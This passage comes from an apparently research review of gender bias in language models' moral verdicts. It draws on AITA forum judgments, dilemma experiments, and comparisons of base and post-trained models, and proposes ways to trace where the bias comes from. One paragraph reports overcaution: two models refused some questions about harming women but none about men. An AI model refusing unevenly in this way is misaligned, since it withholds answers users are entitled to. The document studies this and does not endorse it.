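Every model labelled sentences about women "fair" more often than the same sentences about men. The difference ranged from 2.4 percentage points in the smallest DeepSeek model to 14 points in Gemma 2 27B. Most models favoured non-binary people even more. Llama 3.1 8B labelled their sentences "fair" 19 points more often than women's and 29.5 points more often than men's. (Fernandes and colleagues print the same two figures for Grok 4, which is probably a copying error.)

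Part of the gap may come from the wording, because some versions add "as a man" or "as a woman" to the claim. A person who says "I, as a man, deserve a raise" seems to offer his gender as a reason, and a reader could fairly object to that. Comparing only the versions with "he" and "she" would avoid this problem.

The preference for non-binary people is hard to trace to AITA. The studies of its verdicts compare only men and women, and posts with the usual age and gender markers include few examples of voters clearing non-binary posters. Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models associate non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality and inclusion. A model could learn this association from the wider culture or from post-training, and it could favour women over men for similar reasons.

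### Violence to prevent a catastrophe

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, make the most detailed case that the bias comes from post-training. They asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 answered 1 all fifty times when the harm was harassing a woman. When it was harassing a man, the average answer was 3.34, close to the 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life.

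They then asked about abuse and torture. GPT-4 again answered 1 for abusing a woman, but averaged 4.2 for abusing a man. For torture, the averages were 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their last experiment varied the gender of both people. A bomb-disposal expert can stop a nuclear bomb only by kidnapping an innocent passer-by and hurting them, because the code depends on chemical signs of extreme stress. GPT-4 answered twenty times for each combination. (Two of the averages below follow from differences that Fulgu and Capraro report.)

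| Who uses violence | Against Adam | Against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The victim's gender affected the rating somewhat more than the expert's did. Changing the victim from a man to a woman lowered the rating by 2.1 or 3.3 points, while changing the expert from a woman to a man lowered it by 1.35 or 2.55 points.

Fulgu and Capraro argue that ordinary text is unlikely to produce this pattern. GPT-4 objected more to harassing or abusing a woman than a man, but not to torturing one. If it had learned a general tendency to protect women, the difference should have appeared for torture too, and not just for harassment and abuse, which are central to public debate about the treatment of women. GPT-4 also objected more strongly to harassing a woman than to killing someone, whereas only 13% of people in one survey considered rape worse than homicide.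 When asked to rank all these acts, it did not distinguish by gender. Fulgu and Capraro infer that human trainers passed on a sensitivity to certain subjects without intending to create a double standard.

The argument is plausible but indirect, because they tested no base model. People also write far more about the abuse of women than of men, so a base model could learn to react strongly to the phrase "abuse a woman". The ranking doesn't settle the question either, because putting men and women side by side makes a double standard easy to notice and avoid, wherever the model learned it.

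Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the bias comes from post-training. Fulgu and Capraro showed GPT-3.5 a child's sentence about drawing a self-portrait of a boy with blond curls and asked it to imagine the writer. It described a girl nine times out of ten, and in five of those cases it later mentioned diversity as a reason. Developers train assistants to value diversity, but a model's explanation of its answer can be plausible and still made up afterwards.

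### Ten newer models

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, which Capraro co-wrote, repeated two of these experiments in 2026 on ten models from nine companies. Each model gave fifty answers to each question about abuse or torture. The table shows how many points more acceptable each model rated the act when the victim was a man.

| Model | Abuse | Torture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 6.00 | 1.80 |
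| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.52 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.13 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.68 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.66 (not significant) | 1.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Seven models showed a significant gap, and in all seven it favoured women. Of the three without a gap, Llama 4 Scout and Copilot rejected every act and DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted every act, so the lack of a gap does not prove that these models treat men and women alike.

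The models' biases ran in opposite directions only in the other experiment, which asked them to imagine who had written a childish sentence. Two models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more often than they attributed stereotypically feminine ones to boys, and three did the reverse. GPT-5.5 showed no difference, although OpenAI's older models had shown a large one. Across both experiments, eight of the ten models had some asymmetry. On the moral questions, the models differed in how much they favoured women and for which acts.

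These results weaken the argument from torture. GPT-5.5 protected women from torture almost as much as from abuse, and Mistral Small 4 showed a significant gap only for torture. The 2026 study also gives more weight to pretraining as a possible cause, suggesting that the models may be amplifying a human intuition already in their training text, since people in earlier experiments were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman.

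The refusals are easier to link to post-training, because developers teach assistants when to decline. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8 questions about women and none about men. The averages exclude these refusals, so they probably understate how strongly the two models objected to harming women.

Every figure in the table comes from fifty answers to one sentence, so it shows how consistently a model responds to that sentence but not how it would respond to other dilemmas. GAMA-Bench uses each question only once but covers many more situations, so it better shows how general the bias is.

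### Age

These experiments do not test whether models blame older people more. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* cites work by Hatemo and colleagues (2025), who gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models versions of the trolley problem. Age, gender and nationality all affected whom the models chose to save, and nationality mattered most. But preferring to save a young person over an old one is different from believing that the old person behaved worse in a quarrel.

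*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined how a model's answers change with the description of a person. Instruction training widened the differences in reading level between age groups. Post-training can therefore make a model more sensitive to age, at least in how it writes. A model might explain a family dispute to a 70-year-old at a different reading level without changing its verdict.

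Age made little difference to verdicts on AITA and only a small difference on the two advice forums. If forum verdicts were the main source of the models' bias, the models should therefore show much less bias about age than about gender. A strong age bias would suggest another source.

### How the models' pattern compares with the forum's

The models resemble AITA's voters in some respects.

| | AITA's voters | Models judging AITA stories |
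|---|---|---|
| Whom they blame more | Men | Men |
| Effect of the poster's gender in the same story | Probably six points at most, possibly none | One or two points |
| Effect of the counter-party's gender | Not measured | Three to nine points |
| Where the gap is largest | Friendship and relationships | Mainly romantic relationships |
| Where the gap is small | Family | Family and friends |
| Posters blamed overall | About 20% | 4% to 25% |

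(The six-point limit comes from the matched pairs of Betti and colleagues, in which the counter-party's gender often differed as well.)

The similarities are weak evidence that the models learned their bias from the forum. People's expectations of men and women are firmest in romantic relationships, so novels, advice columns and raters' opinions would probably lead to the same pattern. Stronger evidence would be an oddity that AITA shares with the models but not with other writing. For example, if both AITA's voters and the models were unusually hard on one gender in disputes about weddings, the match would be less likely to be a coincidence.

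The forum could still be the source of the models' bias despite the small direct effect in the matched pairs, because a model can learn to use gender as a shortcut even from fair voters' verdicts.

Xi and Singh reported that men are also blamed more when they are the counter-party, which fits the models' tendency to clear people who are in conflict with men. But this is only an association, and in disputes between a man and a woman it largely restates the finding that men are blamed more as posters. Disputes between two men or two women would be more useful. If voters blamed female posters more often in disputes with women than in disputes with men, and the stories were otherwise alike, the forum would have the same counter-party effect as the models.

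The models' leniency is better evidence that something besides forum verdicts affects their judgments. Many models clear posters whom the forum blamed, and developers have reason to train assistants to be agreeable. But a lenient model's gender gap could come from the forum. Suppose a base model blames 21% of men and 15% of women for similar stories, as AITA's voters did in the matched pairs. If post-training then divided everyone's odds of blame by four, the model would blame 6.2% of men and 4.2% of women. The gap would fall from six points to two, but the odds ratio would stay at about 1.5, the same as the forum's.

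### What the differences between models imply

Models from the same company often differ in how biased they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated abusing a man 5.5 points more acceptable than abusing a woman, while the gap for Claude Fable 5 was less than a third of a point. GPT-5.5 had a gap of five points and Microsoft Copilot had none, although Copilot described itself as using a model from the GPT-5 family. If these models share most of their pretraining text, the amount of forum text in it cannot explain the differences, and later training or the instructions built into each product must have a large effect. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish enough about their training data to show how much text the models share.

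Two of the models Sharma and colleagues tested are versions of Qwen, which allows a closer comparison. Qwen-32B blamed posters about six times as often as the version retrained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning. But judging by how many verdicts flipped in each direction, changing the counter-party from a man to a woman had a similar effect on the odds of blame in both. If both started from similar base models, later training changed how often they assigned blame much more than how they weighed gender. This evidence is suggestive, but researchers would still need to test the base model itself.

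Differences between models do not rule out a shared source either, because two developers could start from the same forum text and one could then train away most of the bias. Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Many developers use the same web archives, and some train their models on answers from other companies' models, as with the DeepSeek-style version of Qwen. A preference that began in one company's post-training could spread this way even to models whose developers had never used AITA.

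### One model before and after post-training

*Harsher on Male?* provides the most direct evidence on moral judgment, from an additional test of several versions of Qwen3-4B on GAMA-Bench. The table shows the average blame scores in conflicts between partners.

| Version | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 48.9 | 23.3 | 25.6 |
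| Trained to reason at length | 71.5 | 33.1 | 38.4 |

The base model already gave men more blame, which suggests that pretraining contributes to the bias. The gap was more than three times as large after instruction training, and larger still in the version that reasons before it answers. Part of that growth came from a rise in blame overall. Post-training strengthened the bias less when measured by the ratio of the man's score to the woman's, which was 1.6 in the base model, 2.1 in the instruction-trained version and 2.2 in the reasoning version.

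The gap shows no such trend in public conflicts, where it was 9.9 points in the base model, 12.9 after training on instructions and 6.7 in the reasoning version. Post-training therefore seems to have mattered mostly for couples, or for posters in conflict with someone of a stated gender.

A base model is also hard to test with an open question because it may continue the narrator's story instead of giving advice. Such a reply would get a low blame score whatever the narrator's gender, which would make the base model look less biased than it is. The base model even showed the opposite pattern in its condemning words, using more of them about women in conflicts between partners. Developers may also include text written by assistants in pretraining, in which case even a base model would have learned from someone else's post-training. The result also comes from three versions of one small model,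 so it may not hold for other companies' models.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a more open model, OLMo 3, through every stage of post-training. They asked it for short narratives about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and recorded whether the model made the person a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on sample answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap substantially, so only the increase over the base model is certain. Some of that increase may be due to the base model's prompt, which they had to word differently because the base model does not follow instructions.

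When Gadhia and colleagues did state the gender, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men (by 0.20 standard deviations). Post-training made the portrayals of both less favourable, but more so for men, so the difference grew. Portraying someone's career favourably is closer to moral judgment than choosing a gender for a nurse or a carpenter, but it doesn't judge the person's conduct.

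Other comparisons disagree about what post-training does:

- *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate places with men or women, found that the base version of Llama 3 8B strongly favoured men in every public space. The instruction-trained version shifted towards women in some of them.
- *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that training on instructions generally raised the level of expertise in the answers but hardly changed the order of demographic groups.
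- *GG-BBQ* (2025), a set of German questions about gender bias, showed no consistent difference between base models and instruction-trained ones.

The effect of post-training on gender bias evidently varies with the model, the training material and the kind of bias. Results about occupations or places therefore cannot show how post-training affected the models' verdicts on quarrels.

### Following a bias from the corpus to the model

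Research on political bias offers a precedent for tracing a model's bias to its pretraining text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured the political leanings of pretrained models and found that the models reinforced the polarisation in their training text. Hate speech and misinformation detectors built on these models inherited the biases. If the same holds for gender, a preference learned from verdicts on quarrels could affect how a model moderates comments or assesses workplace complaints.

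Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified large samples of open models' training data by political leaning and compared the stances in the data with those of the models. The two were strongly correlated. The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

To support their view that the bias comes from post-training, Fulgu and Capraro cited earlier work that found liberal bias in finished assistants but not in base models. Ceron and colleagues' findings make this comparison with politics much less useful as support. Still, a correlation cannot show that the text caused the stances, and moral verdicts may not follow the same pattern as political opinions.

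*How far can bias go?* (2024) applied a similar approach to gender. For each of 220 occupations, it sampled up to 100,000 documents from Dolma, the open corpus that includes Reddit, and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. It then compared these counts with the output of OLMo, a model trained on Dolma. According to Gadhia and colleagues, the base model amplified the biases in the corpus, and training on instructions reduced them but did not remove the stereotypes.

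A similar count could show how often "your wife" appears near "YTA" in Dolma, but a tally of verdicts against men could be a poor guide to a model's bias. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female than male words in the sample answers used to train OLMo 3, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in that data were male. Neither figure explains why the model began to write about women so much more often.

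### Experiments that could settle the cause

The rewritten stories of Sharma and colleagues would work well for comparing a base model with its later versions. The base model would not need to answer a question. Researchers could place a story before an unfinished comment and read off the probabilities the model gives to "YTA" and "NTA". The effect of the counter-party's gender would then be

gap = ln [ P(YTA | woman) / P(NTA | woman) ] − ln [ P(YTA | man) / P(NTA | man) ]

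where "woman" and "man" refer to the counter-party and everything else in the story stays the same. If a stage of training divided the odds of blame by the same number in every story, both logarithms would fall equally and the gap would not change. The measure therefore separates a change in gender bias from a general increase in leniency.

The model would need to be tested with both an unfinished AITA comment, which leads it to imitate the forum, and a plain question about who was wrong, which does not. If the gap appeared only with the unfinished comment, the model would have learned how AITA users vote without applying that pattern elsewhere. If it appeared with both prompts before post-training, it must have come from pretraining, though other text could be the source just as easily as AITA.

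Researchers could separate the forum's effect from that of other writing by training copies of a model on different versions of an open corpus. One version would keep all of AITA, another would keep the stories but remove the comments, and another would remove both. Comparing the models would show whether any bias came from the verdicts or from the way posters describe men and women. The researchers would also have to remove copies and retellings of the excluded text that appear on other websites.

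Removing the forum could have a smaller effect than the ordinary variation between training runs, because four years of AITA make up about 0.02% of Dolma by the rough estimate given earlier. Researchers would need several runs of each version, and some control runs that leave out the same amount of text from other forums. The models must also be large enough to show the bias. On GAMA-Bench's conflicts between partners, the gap was 3 points for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 24 points for the one with 4 billion. Giving an existing base model extra training on AITA would take less compute, but it would show only that the forum can create or strengthen the bias, not that it did so in models already in use.

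Researchers could also try to trace a particular verdict to the training documents that influenced it. A search for matching phrases can find AITA comments that resemble a model's reply, but the same phrases may occur in thousands of other places. Better methods estimate how much the probability of a verdict would change if a given document were left out of training. These estimates are approximate for large models, so researchers should check them by removing the documents and training again. They would also have to trace the difference between the verdicts on two gender-swapped versions of the same quarrel, because otherwise they might only find the documents from which the model learned to judge quarrels in general.

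Training on gender-swapped stories could test how strongly models respond to the forum's verdicts. If adding swapped copies to the original stories reduced a model's bias, developers would have a useful remedy but still wouldn't know the cause, since balanced examples could also correct a bias from novels or from raters. Replacing the stories with swapped copies, so that women were judged at fault more often than men, would be more informative. A model that reversed its preference after a small amount of this training would be very sensitive to such verdicts. If it still favoured women after a large amount, the forum's small share of the original corpus probably did not cause the bias.

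The preference models used in post-training need a separate test. *SPAGBias* gave two of them pairs of answers that differed only in gender and recorded which answer scored higher. For AITA stories, researchers could compare the scores of a reply that blames the poster and one that clears them, then repeat the comparison with the counter-party's gender changed. If the blaming reply scored higher relative to the other when the counter-party was a woman, post-training with that preference model would push an assistant towards the bias. Repeating the test on a preference model trained without Reddit votes would show whether the forum's users had contributed to that shift.
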